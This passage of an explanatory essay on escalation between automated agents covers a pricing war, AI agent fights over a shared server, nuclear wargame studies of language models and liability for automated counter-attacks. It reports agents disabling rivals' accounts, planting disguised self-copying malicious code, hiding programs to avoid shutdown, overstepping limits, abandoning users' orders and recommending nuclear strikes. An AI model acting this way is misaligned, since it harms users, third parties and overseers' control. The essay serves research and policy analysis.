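In April 2011, two Amazon sellers were each asking millions of dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, while used copies started at $35.54. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Eisen describes following the prices and working out the rules behind them.

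Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of another seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to undercut bordeebook slightly. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy. It had more positive reviews than most sellers, so it could hope to charge extra, then buy profnath's copy if anybody placed an order.

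Each rule makes sense alone, but together they raised the price by about 27% each full round. In the reaction model, *a* is 0.9983, *b* is 1.270589, and *g* and *h* are zero, so a full round multiplies the price by *ab*, or about 1.268. Nobody recorded the starting prices, but a book that started at $50 would pass $23 million in about 55 rounds, or nearly eight weeks at one round a day.

Most of the increase in dollars came in the last ten rounds. Bordeebook's price was about $2.2 million when Eisen's lab first noticed the book, and it peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

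The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. That was still 1.27 times profnath's price, so bordeebook's program was evidently still using its old rule. If profnath's program had also returned to its old rule, the prices would have passed $23 million again in about 51 rounds.

Only one program was pushing prices up. The other undercut it by 0.17%, which was too little to offset a markup of 27%. If bordeebook's multiplier had been below 1.0017, the product of the two multipliers would have been below 1 and prices would have fallen, as they do when the two kettle shops undercut each other.

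The episode did little harm because nobody had to buy the book. It is useful evidence because outsiders could see the complete reaction rules, which they rarely can in a conflict. Eisen thought it very unlikely that the lab had found the only such case.

### Three agents and one server

AI agents can react in far more ways than a pricing program. In August 2026, Anthropic published the experiment mentioned at the start, in which agents with incompatible orders fought over a server. The company got the idea from a behaviour it had seen in real use, but it doesn't describe the original case.

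Each run used three copies of the same Claude model, which all had to rewrite the same Python program on a shared server. One user wanted it in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. At first, none of the agents knew the others existed. Anthropic watched each group for four hours and ran 120 episodes for each model.

Agents of every model quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. They also planted harmful code that appeared to come from another agent. The attacks grew more aggressive over time, and some of the malicious programs could copy themselves.

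The agents sometimes recognised the risks. One running Mythos Preview noted that it could cut off the others' access, which would be "potentially harmful to real colleagues". But it also thought the alternative might be an endless fight that left the server unusable.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds.

| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All agents but one stopped taking part |
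| Truce | All agents agreed to stand down or settle the matter another way |
| Not settled | The conflict continued until time ran out |

The two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended 60% to 61% of their runs by force and left the rest unsettled, according to the newsletter LobsterBlog. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

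In many of the truces, the agents worked out that their rivals had different orders rather than hostile intentions. They apologised, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict in writing and asked a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote "I behaved badly" after hiding a program from the others.

#### What counts as a truce

The 98% figure describes how the fights ended, not whether they happened. In some Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 runs, one agent locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and may use force sooner.

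Some truces also left users without what they had asked for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which language made the program perform best and to keep that version. The Rust agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be "seen as metric shopping". The losing agents then stopped following their users' instructions.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that such a truce ends the conflict between the agents but fails the users who gave the orders. This is mostly right, but the three orders were incompatible, so at least two users would have been disappointed anyway. The agents' mistake was choosing which users to disappoint without asking. Agents can avoid this by pausing the work and referring the choice to a person, but Anthropic's count does not separate truces of that kind from those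 in which the agents make the choice themselves.

#### How much the experiment can tell us

With 120 runs per model, chance can't explain the difference between truces in 98% of runs and truces in none. But every run used the same scenario, and all the agents were Claude models. *The Agents Called a Truce* notes that the researchers deliberately gave the agents conflicting tasks and full control of the server, a combination that is rare in ordinary use. The results therefore show what can happen after a conflict starts, but they don't measure how often conflicts start.

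Anthropic has also seen agents fight when nobody had set them against each other. Several Mythos 5 agents were working on maths problems, and a flawed setup sometimes put them in the same folder, where they shared files and a limit on requests. Many shut down the agents they were sharing with, and some disguised their own programs or created decoys to avoid being shut down. Solving the maths problems didn't require stopping other agents, so competition for shared resources was apparently enough to start the conflict.

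The agents may also know that they are doing something wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports that the model occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. In some of those cases, measurements of its internal activity indicated that it was aware of overstepping. Telling agents that their rivals are not hostile might therefore solve only part of the problem.

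### Separating the causes

At least five things could have made these contests worse: strong reactions, misread intentions, identical behaviour, speed and the lack of anyone to appeal to. Most of the cases involve several of these at once, so they are little help in judging how much each one matters.

#### Strong reactions

The rise in the book's price is the clearest evidence that reaction strength matters, because the two multipliers account for all of it. Changing one of them would have been enough to reverse it.

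The server experiment gives less direct evidence. Anthropic gave different models the same task, so the differences in outcomes must come from the models, but a newer model differs from an older one in many ways. Anthropic suspects the older ones did worse because they failed to consider the other agents' goals. It also thinks agents need the judgment to stop and ask a person when instructions are unclear. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

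Anderson warns that more aggressive training may make agents pursue their tasks so persistently that small mistakes in their instructions lead to surprising conflicts.

#### Misread intentions

The agents in the server experiment assumed hostility before they had evidence of it, and their reaction helped make the assumption true. After one agent had disabled another's account, the second had good reason to consider the first hostile. But Anthropic didn't report a version in which the agents knew about the conflicting orders from the start, so it's unclear how many of the fights came from the misunderstanding and how many from the orders themselves.

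Ferraz and Houf (2026) isolated the effect of beliefs about an opponent in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*. They had 1,395 people play 30 rounds of an auction for a prize of 100 points. Both players paid their final bid, but only the higher bidder won the prize. Suppose you have bid 95 and your opponent 100. If you stop, you lose 95 points. If you bid 105 and win, you lose only 5. Your opponent then faces the same choice, so the bidding can climb far above the value of the prize. In 14.2% of the pairs, the average final price was above 100.

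The researchers varied what they told people about their opponent separately from who the opponent was, and everything they told them was true. Telling people that their opponent was or might be human raised the median price by 6.7 points, while telling them it might be an AI trained to play optimally lowered it by 8.8 points. These effects are substantial relative to the median price of about 56 among people who were told nothing and faced another human.

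The descriptions changed how often people raised their own bid when they were already ahead, but didn't noticeably change how often they answered a rival's bid. In the reaction model, this looks more like a change in *g*, what a side does unprovoked, than in *a*. Ferraz and Houf didn't plan this part of the analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. Their study also tested only people, and AI agents might respond to the descriptions differently.

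#### Identical behaviour

If an agent's reaction multiplier is 1.1, a fight between two copies of it escalates, because the product of their multipliers is 1.21, which is above 1. Against an agent with a multiplier of 0.8, the product is 0.88 and the fight settles. Two copies of the second agent would settle even sooner, with a product of 0.64. Using one model on every side therefore makes the outcome depend heavily on that model's multiplier.

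Anthropic has plenty of evidence that copies of a model make similar decisions. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their version of the code the same name. The company also blames similar decisions for the flooded job queue described earlier. Agents' programs requested a turn 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted only about one request in 20,500.

But identical behaviour may not have been necessary. Flooding is the best response whichever model an agent runs on, as in the two-agent table at the beginning. To isolate the effect of similarity, researchers would have to compare groups of copies of one model with mixed groups under the same rules. Anthropic reported no such comparison for the queue or the server.

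#### Speed

Speed affects how far a contest gets before somebody stops it, but not whether *ab* is above 1. The book's 55 rounds would take 55 days at one round a day and 55 seconds at one a second.

Slowness alone didn't protect the booksellers, because apparently nobody was checking. Trading in the flash crash was much faster, yet a five-second pause seems to have helped. How far a contest escalates depends on how many rounds pass before someone notices and can act. No experiment described here changed only the speed of the contest, so the separate effect of speed has been calculated rather than measured.

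#### Nobody to appeal to

People in a dispute at work can ask a manager to decide, and they often have a reputation to protect. Anthropic writes that agents have "no court to appeal to, and no colleague who remembers them". This probably contributed to the fights over the server, since a manager could have quickly settled the choice of language. But Anthropic didn't compare groups that could reach a manager with groups that couldn't.

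The best evidence comes from agents that weren't adversaries. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight agents made better use of a shared computer. But naming a leader isn't always enough. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, telling the agents that one of them was the chief executive made little difference, and the games were still bad.

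*The Agents Called a Truce* suggests one reason is that the chief executive had a title but couldn't cancel work, control a budget or refer unclear questions to a person. This is plausible, but building a good game also takes skills unrelated to authority. A better test would put a leader with those powers in charge of the three agents fighting over the server.

### What holds escalation back

In Richardson's original equations, the main brake is cost. He wrote the rate at which one side's arms grow as:

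d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *αx* + *g*

Here *k* is the strength of the side's reaction, and *α* is what he called fatigue, the burden of keeping up its own arms. When *x* stops changing, it equals (*k*/*α*)*y* + *g*/*α*, so the simpler model's multiplier *a* corresponds to *k*/*α*. Doubling *α* halves the multiplier. If two sides each had a multiplier of 1.1, doubling *α* for both would cut the product from 1.21 to about 0.30.

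Many actions take a machine almost no effort. A person who asks for a turn on a computer soon gets tired of asking, but a program can send 30 requests a second all night. Charging agents for each request, or giving them a limited budget, would partly replace the limit that fatigue places on people.

A contest is also more likely to settle if each side responds only to the gap between itself and its rival. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* covers a version of the equations in which each side tries to close that gap but is still held back by the burden of its own arms. Each side's multiplier is then below 1, so the contest always settles. Richardson rejected this version as a full account of nations because arms races do happen. It could still be a sensible rule for designing agents, which can be built without a government's fear of falling behind.

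A fixed limit, by contrast, caps the damage without removing the cause. If bordeebook's program had refused to charge more than $200, both prices would have stopped at around $200. But the limit would have had to block a further increase every day, and the book would still have cost too much. A limit is therefore most useful when nobody knows how strongly the other side will react.

In a shared queue, agents can also back off by waiting longer after each refusal. An agent that waits one second after its first refused request and doubles the wait each time will make 12 requests in an hour, compared with 108,000 at 30 a second. This works well if the system enforces it on everyone, but if it is voluntary, the agents that ignore it get more turns. *The Agents Called a Truce* therefore recommends building waiting times and request limits into the system instead of leaving them to the agents.

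Restricting agents' access can make their most harmful moves impossible. *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other*, an advisory from Thailand's computer emergency team (ThaiCERT), recommends giving agents access only to what they need and keeping them away from core systems. If agents can't disable accounts, they can't lock each other out, but they can still overwrite shared files.

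Finally, agents can make peace themselves, as Mythos 5 often did, but they may not learn to do this if they learn mainly from fights. In Ferraz and Houf's auction, two people sometimes fell into taking turns winning at low prices. Both players profited in 14.9% of human pairs, but in only 5.1% of pairs where one player was an AI agent. The agents had learned from 206 human pairs, and both players had profited in only 28 of those, so the agents had seen few successful truces.

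## Could AI systems on opposing sides turn a crisis into a war?

The textbook's price climbed for weeks without hurting anybody, and a person could have stopped the fight over the server at any time. The same kind of contest would be far more dangerous between armed forces. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warns of a "flash war", by analogy with the flash crash. In a flash war, automated forces on two sides would react to each other so quickly that a small clash would become a war before any leader could intervene.

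Nobody has observed a flash war, so the case for taking the risk seriously rests on reasoning about how one might unfold and on simulations in which AI models play the leaders of rival nations.

### The argument, step by step

A flash war needs four things to happen:

1. Both sides let machines act without waiting for a person's approval.
2. The machines answer each other's moves with stronger ones.
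3. They do this faster than leaders can step in.
4. Nothing else stops them.

Competition gives militaries a reason to let machines act alone. Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for the podcast of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises the reasoning: armed forces don't necessarily want to remove people from decisions, but they may have little choice if a rival has faster machines. Trading firms bought faster connections for the same reason. The pressure is strongest where seconds decide the outcome, such as when a ship has to shoot down an incoming missile. It is much weaker for decisions such as whether to invade, where taking an hour to think does little harm.

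Machines that act on their own don't necessarily escalate a conflict. In Richardson's reaction model, a contest escalates without limit only if the two sides react strongly enough to each other, however fast they react. A defence system that fires only at missiles heading for its own ship can't escalate very far, but one allowed to attack whatever launched the missile can. The risk therefore depends a lot on the rules each military gives its machines, and militaries keep those rules secret. Like the two booksellers, each side could choose a rule that seems sensible and find out only later how it combines with the other's.

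The comparison with trading is weakest on speed. An order to sell shares takes effect in microseconds, but a drone flying at 150 km/h needs 20 minutes to cover 50 km, and every force eventually runs out of ammunition. These limits give people time to act. They offer less protection when the two forces are within range of each other, as ships in a narrow strait might be, and none against cyberattacks.

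The most worrying difference between markets and battlefields is that fighting is harder to stop. In an article that CNAS (2018) excerpts, Scharre notes that stock markets have circuit breakers, rules that automatically pause trading when a price moves too quickly, while battlefields have nothing similar. In 2010 the exchange could stop buyers and sellers at the same moment, for five seconds, because every order passed through its computers. Nobody has that power over two enemies, and a side that pauses alone may lose its forces. Exchanges also cancelled the most extreme trades after the flash crash, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Low share prices also attract buyers, who help prices recover, whereas a weakened fleet may attract another attack.

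A short, unintended clash between forces already in range is therefore more plausible than a war fought without leaders. But leaders would then have to respond, perhaps with people dead and no clear record of who fired first. AI systems could start a war this way even if people made all the later decisions.

### Drones in Ukraine

Drones in Ukraine already carry out parts of an attack without a pilot. Both armies jam the radio links that pilots depend on, so developers have added software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight after the pilot has picked a target. Ukraine also uses small interceptor drones against the long-range attack drones that Russia sends towards Ukrainian cities. As of 2025, pilots usually flew the interceptors close to their targets, and on some models software handled the final approach. In these designs, a person still decides what to attack.

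Other weapons may leave people with less control. In *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, Mills (2026) reports that supporters of a treaty pointed to AI-powered weapons already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. "AI-powered" could mean anything from navigating to choosing whom to kill, so it is unclear from the term how much control people have kept.

Combat between drones in Ukraine doesn't test the flash-war argument, because Russia and Ukraine were already at war. But it shows that jamming, as well as the desire for speed, pushes armies towards autonomy. A drone that can't contact its pilot has to continue alone or fail. It also can't receive an order to stop, which would matter a great deal if leaders were trying to calm a crisis.

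### Eight nations for two weeks

Simulations can show whether AI models tend to escalate, but not how speed affects escalation, because the players take turns and the game pauses until each one moves. The models also play national leaders or their advisers, which is a very different job from steering a drone.

The best-known early experiment is by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Eight fictional nations, all run by copies of one model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day they could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Another model described the consequences. The researchers ran five models through three scenarios, ten times each. These are the results for the neutral scenario, in which nobody had attacked anybody at the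 start:

| Model | Nuclear actions as a share of all actions | Average per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0% | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.20% | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.08% | 20.4 |

GPT-3.5's small share still amounts to more than one nuclear action every two weeks, because the eight nations took nearly 600 actions in a run. GPT-4-Base, which is GPT-4 before it was trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its justification for a nuclear attack.

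Nuclear attacks were the extreme cases, but every model built up its armed forces in every scenario, and none became significantly more peaceful over the two weeks. Rivera and colleagues also scored how aggressive the nations' actions were, and in some runs this score rose by more than half in a single day without obvious warning.

These models are long out of date, but the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base still suggests that a model's training matters a great deal. The problem persists in some newer models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 later models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

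### Nuclear crises between newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three more recent models against each other: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21. The players led two nuclear-armed states in a dispute over territory. Every turn, each player announced what it meant to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one it announced. There were 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

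The game also included accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that took it knew the escalation was unintended. At 10% per action, a player who takes seven such actions has a 52% chance of at least one accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning smaller ones aimed at the battlefield, in 95% of games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, one that would destroy the enemy's country. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme action, and an accident in the game raised it to the maximum.

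Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made an opponent back down. The other side reduced its own level of escalation after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. Neither side used any of the eight options for concession in any of the 21 games.

#### What deadlines did

Twelve of the games had a deadline and nine were open-ended. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two kinds.

| | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
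|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude's wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini's wins against other models | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2's typical highest action | Nuclear posturing | Beyond a strategic nuclear threat |

GPT-5.2 held back in games without a deadline, even as its opponents took territory. When there was a deadline, it seemed to accept that gradual losses would still end in defeat. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, and its opponent, Gemini, predicted that it would stick to conventional weapons. GPT-5.2 then launched a large set of tactical nuclear strikes, which it called "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident escalated them into all-out war.

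The deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a government fighting for survival, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios. The number of games is also small. Still, a safety test without a deadline would have been badly misleading about GPT-5.2.

### When only cooperation avoids disaster

In Payne's game, one side's territorial gain is the other's loss, but in many real dangers both sides lose if neither gives way. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short stories about high-stakes decisions, each built on one of six standard games. A model read the story from each side in turn and chose an action for both, in effect playing against itself.

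In one story, the model plays a defence minister who must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and racing ahead, while a rival faces the same choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, with racing ahead as defection. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to race, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits.

Other stories use the game of Chicken, which resembles a military standoff. Two drivers speed towards each other. The one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both crash. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the best response to a driver who won't swerve is to swerve.

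Across all the stories, the models reached the outcome with the highest combined benefit 61% of the time. They did so 47% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 77% in Chicken, so the threat of a shared catastrophe seems to restrain them. But individual models differed widely. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98% and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 2%. When different models faced each other, the average score over all the games was 6 points lower.

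Small changes in presentation also affected the score. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, adding numerical payoffs to the story lowered it by 10.6 points on average. A military planner who sets out the options in a table of payoffs might therefore get more aggressive advice than one who describes the situation in words.

Cobben and colleagues then tried five remedies on six of the models. The most effective, a trusted mediator who recommended an action to each side, raised the score by 31 points. But two remedies made things worse in Chicken. Contracts raised the share of mutual crashes from 6% to 38%, and messages between the sides raised it to 26%. When told that the other side would swerve, the models often drove straight on, and if both sides do this, they crash.

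Each remedy was only text in the prompt, so these results don't show that a real mediator would do as well or that a real hotline between governments would backfire. Another AI model, GPT-5.1, wrote the stories and screened them for quality, and people checked only 30. The results are more useful for comparing models and wordings than for estimating how often a real crisis would end badly.

### Would people have done better?

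Payne did not have people play the same game. Some of them might also have used nuclear weapons, since nobody dies in a game. This makes it hard to judge the 95% rate of nuclear use against real history, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945.

The most direct comparison is *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which 214 national security experts and several language models played through a fictional US-China crisis. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, but the study's own summary reports considerable agreement overall, with significant differences in individual actions and strategies.

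In the same study, the researchers described some of the simulated players as pacifists and others as aggressive sociopaths, but this made no significant difference to what the models did. An army that used such models to rehearse a crisis might therefore learn little about how an unusually cautious or reckless enemy leader would behave.

### How far to trust the games

One objection is that the models are imitating what they have read. Novels and strategy books contain far more about how wars start than about crises that ended peacefully, and Rivera and colleagues suspect that the academic literature's focus on escalation influenced the models. Payne's game also encourages imitation, because its two states resemble the US and the Soviet Union around 1960 and the briefing describes one leader as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures. Gemini's remarks about using its "reputation for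 unpredictability" partly repeat that briefing.

Payne replies that models given the same briefing behaved very differently from each other and kept their styles when they changed sides. This shows that the choice of model matters, but not that the briefing had no effect. Even if the models were only imitating strategy books, that would be little reassurance. A model that had learned bad habits from those books would repeat them in a real crisis, because its instructions would be full of the same vocabulary.

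The scenarios may also push models towards violence. In Payne's game, the side that takes the more extreme action generally gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead wins outright. Conceding while the opponent attacks therefore loses ground, which is a simpler explanation for the absence of concessions than Payne's suggestion that training may have caused it. But the rules didn't make nuclear war unavoidable. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

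Models choose nuclear weapons much less often when the questions are more varied. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) had experts write 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers on escalation. Payne's figure of 95% is higher partly because each of his games involved many decisions. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 choices in total. If each choice had a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the highest rate for any of the eight models, about 45% of games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scoring, the accidents and the way players answered each other's attacks.

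#### Models as advisers

Armed forces are already bringing language models into planning and analysis, and officials who are short of time may come to follow the models' advice without much thought. That advice could influence a decision to go to war even though, as Payne agrees, nobody proposes letting a chatbot make the decision.

The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues gives some idea of what that advice would be like. The models rarely recommended using nuclear weapons, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. The researchers asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on escalation for only 43% of questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some answers and neither in others, so an official who asked only once wouldn't know that the next answer might have been the opposite.

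The advice also depended on the country. Models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the US. The difference might reflect real differences in military doctrine, and Jensen and colleagues don't call it bias. Several of them work for Scale AI, which builds military planning systems for the US government, but the results don't make such systems look good.

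Wording can change the advice even more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed nation facing an opponent that couldn't retaliate. A nuclear strike guaranteed victory, but in one version the nation was certain to win without one. In that version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a strike in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When the English prompt also told it to write all its analysis in English, it recommended a strike in 93% of runs. When the same prompt told it to write its analysis in Japanese, it did so in 37%.

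Five of the nine models recommended a strike most of the time in every language. Touchent presented the decision as part of a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear weapons. The game framing may have led the models to treat the decision as less serious. But an official could also get around the refusals by calling a real plan a war game.

### What states have agreed

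In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was a political statement that didn't provide for inspections or penalties. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have now made some commitment of this kind.

Such promises are worth having, but they cover only the final decision. States could still let machines fight with conventional weapons, or let a language model write the options a president chooses from. The promises are also hard to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* argues that nobody can currently verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

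Separate talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons concern weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The convention has 128 member states and makes decisions by consensus. Many governments hoped that its review conference in Geneva would start negotiations on a binding treaty, but the conference ended on 21 November 2026 without doing so.

Instead, a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The US preferred voluntary rules, while Russia argued that existing laws of war were enough. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused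 to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Mills adds that Israel also opposed a binding treaty.

The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules. The experts now have a deadline for writing a text, but a single state can still block the result. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one. Those states could write their own treaty outside the convention, but it wouldn't bind the US or Russia unless those countries joined.

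## Who is responsible when automated systems in conflict cause harm?

If autonomous weapons on two sides start a clash that kills civilians, the governments may argue about who fired first and whether any person is to blame. Similar questions arise outside war when a trading program empties a customer's account, or when a company's security software shuts down a third party's server while responding to an attack.

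Somebody chose to use each of these systems, so a court could usually order some person or company to pay for the harm. It is harder to decide who should pay, how much, and whether anybody deserves blame.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. We normally blame people for what a machine does only if they could control it and could have foreseen the result. But a machine that keeps learning while in use may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias thought it would be unfair to blame either, so society has to give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

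Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong targets, and the more independent it is, the less its choices can be attributed to them. The commanding officer sent it into battle but didn't pick the target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow believed that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

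Critics reply that people still choose to use the machine. Nobody can predict exactly what a tiger will do, but that doesn't excuse someone who takes one to a playground. An officer who sends an unpredictable weapon into a town has likewise risked other people's lives. People can also be at fault for supervising a machine badly. A company that keeps the profits from an agent has a weak case for making strangers bear the losses it causes.

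Deploying a system recklessly or supervising it carelessly is a reason to blame a company, while profiting from the system is only a reason for the company to pay compensation. A company that took every sensible precaution may therefore owe money to the people its system harmed, even though it did nothing wrong.

These replies close most of the gap in practice. For example, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, people had already switched off safeguards and resumed testing after a warning, so there were many human decisions to examine. A gap in blame remains where the risk looked tiny to everyone involved, or where many people each contributed a little. Sparrow's worry also partly remains, because paying a bereaved family doesn't hold anyone to account for a war crime.

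### Each side can blame the other

When two automated systems cause harm by reacting to each other, each owner can blame the other. Suppose agents A and B, owned by different companies, share a network. A mistakes B's heavy traffic for an attack and slows it down. B treats the slowdown as an attack and blocks A. After 40 more exchanges, a pharmacy on the same network goes offline. B's owner says A started it, and A's owner says B overreacted.

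Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action. Here the answer is no for both owners, so each is a cause. But if each agent sends enough traffic to crash the pharmacy's server alone, neither owner counts as a cause under this test, because each can say that the server would have crashed anyway. Courts faced this problem long ago, when separate fires merged and burned down a house. Many hold a person liable if that person's fire would have been enough by itself, and the same reasoning works for traffic.

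It is harder to decide what each owner should have foreseen, because a developer can test its own agent but may never have seen the rival's. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarising the survey by Hammond and colleagues, lists this as one of three problems the law still has to address, along with identifying the agent mainly accountable for a harm and dividing liability among several.

Owners can still be expected to control their own agents. The bookseller bordeebook, for example, could have capped its price whatever its rival did. An agent that answers every move with a stronger one will escalate against any rival that does the same, and its owner can foresee this without knowing anything else about the rival. A court could therefore ask whether each agent's way of reacting was reasonable given the opponents it was likely to meet.

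### A counter-attack that hits a hospital

Imagine that criminals break into a badly secured server at an American hospital and use it to relay an attack on a parcel company. The parcel company's AI security agent traces the attack to the server and disables it. The criminals switch to another relay within minutes. The hospital loses access to its laboratory results for nine hours and spends $600,000 on recovery, and a patient whose results arrive late suffers a lasting injury. The parcel company bought the agent from a security vendor, which built it on another company's language model.

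#### The attacker

The criminals deserve the most blame, since they broke into both networks on purpose. They should have foreseen the harm, even if they never touched the laboratory system and the company's agent switched it off, because attacking someone through a third party's computer invites a response against that computer. But criminals abroad rarely pay compensation, and the hospital may never learn who they were.

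#### The company

The parcel company's main defence is that it was under attack. US law gives this defence little weight once a company acts outside its own network. Lawfare distinguishes monitoring and blocking traffic on one's own network, which is lawful, from "hacking back", which typically means acting on someone else's network. The company could have blocked all traffic from the hospital's server. Disabling the server went further and did little more to protect the company.

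The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, has no exception for victims who hit back. Stener writes in *Delegating Hacking Back* that Congress has twice declined to create one, citing worries about foreign policy, legal immunity and attribution (working out who is really behind an attack). The hospital case is a failure of attribution. Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back* calls the legality of hack-backs an open question, but its definition of hacking back also covers collecting evidence about an attacker, which is much easier to defend than knocking out a bystander's server.

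According to *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, anyone who suffers damage from a violation of the Act can sue. The Act allows such suits only for certain kinds of harm, including interference with a patient's medical care.

The result may depend on what the company told its agent to do. If the company switched on a feature for automatic counter-attacks, it clearly meant the agent to enter other people's computers. If it only told the agent to stop the attack, and the agent disabled the server without being told to, the company can say it never intended to enter anyone else's computer. Because the Act requires intent, this second case could leave a responsibility gap.

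The hospital and patient could then sue for negligence, and would need to show only that the company was careless. Attackers often route their traffic through other people's machines. A careful company would know this and not give an agent the means to act outside its network without a person's approval.

A new federal programme wouldn't help the company. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum President Trump signed in August, lets vetted companies attack foreign cybercrime groups on the government's behalf. Officials must review each operation and approve it in writing before it begins, which rules out a counter-attack that an agent launches by itself within seconds. A company that accidentally hits a computer in the US must stop and report it. The programme's directors also cannot approve operations likely to kill or seriously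 injure anyone.

Agencies may require companies in the programme to put up at least $1 million, which they forfeit if they break their contract. The memorandum doesn't set this money aside for victims. Cooley adds that it is unclear whether working for the government would protect a company from a lawsuit, and that a US contract gives no immunity under foreign law. If the hospital were in Germany, the company could face prosecution there. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that protections for companies were still unresolved in October.

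#### The vendor

The vendor's share of the responsibility depends on how it sold the product. If counter-attacks were on by default, or if the vendor advertised them as safe, it helped create the risk. If it sold a tool for blocking traffic and the parcel company connected that tool to something more powerful, the vendor has a good defence. A clause in the sales contract may limit what the vendor owes the parcel company, but the hospital and the patient are not parties to that contract.

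They would still have trouble suing. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act rules out claims for negligently designed software, so they would have to rely on state law. Many states don't let strangers recover purely financial losses through negligence claims. This rule could leave the hospital with much of its $600,000 bill, but it wouldn't block the patient's injury claim.

#### The model developer

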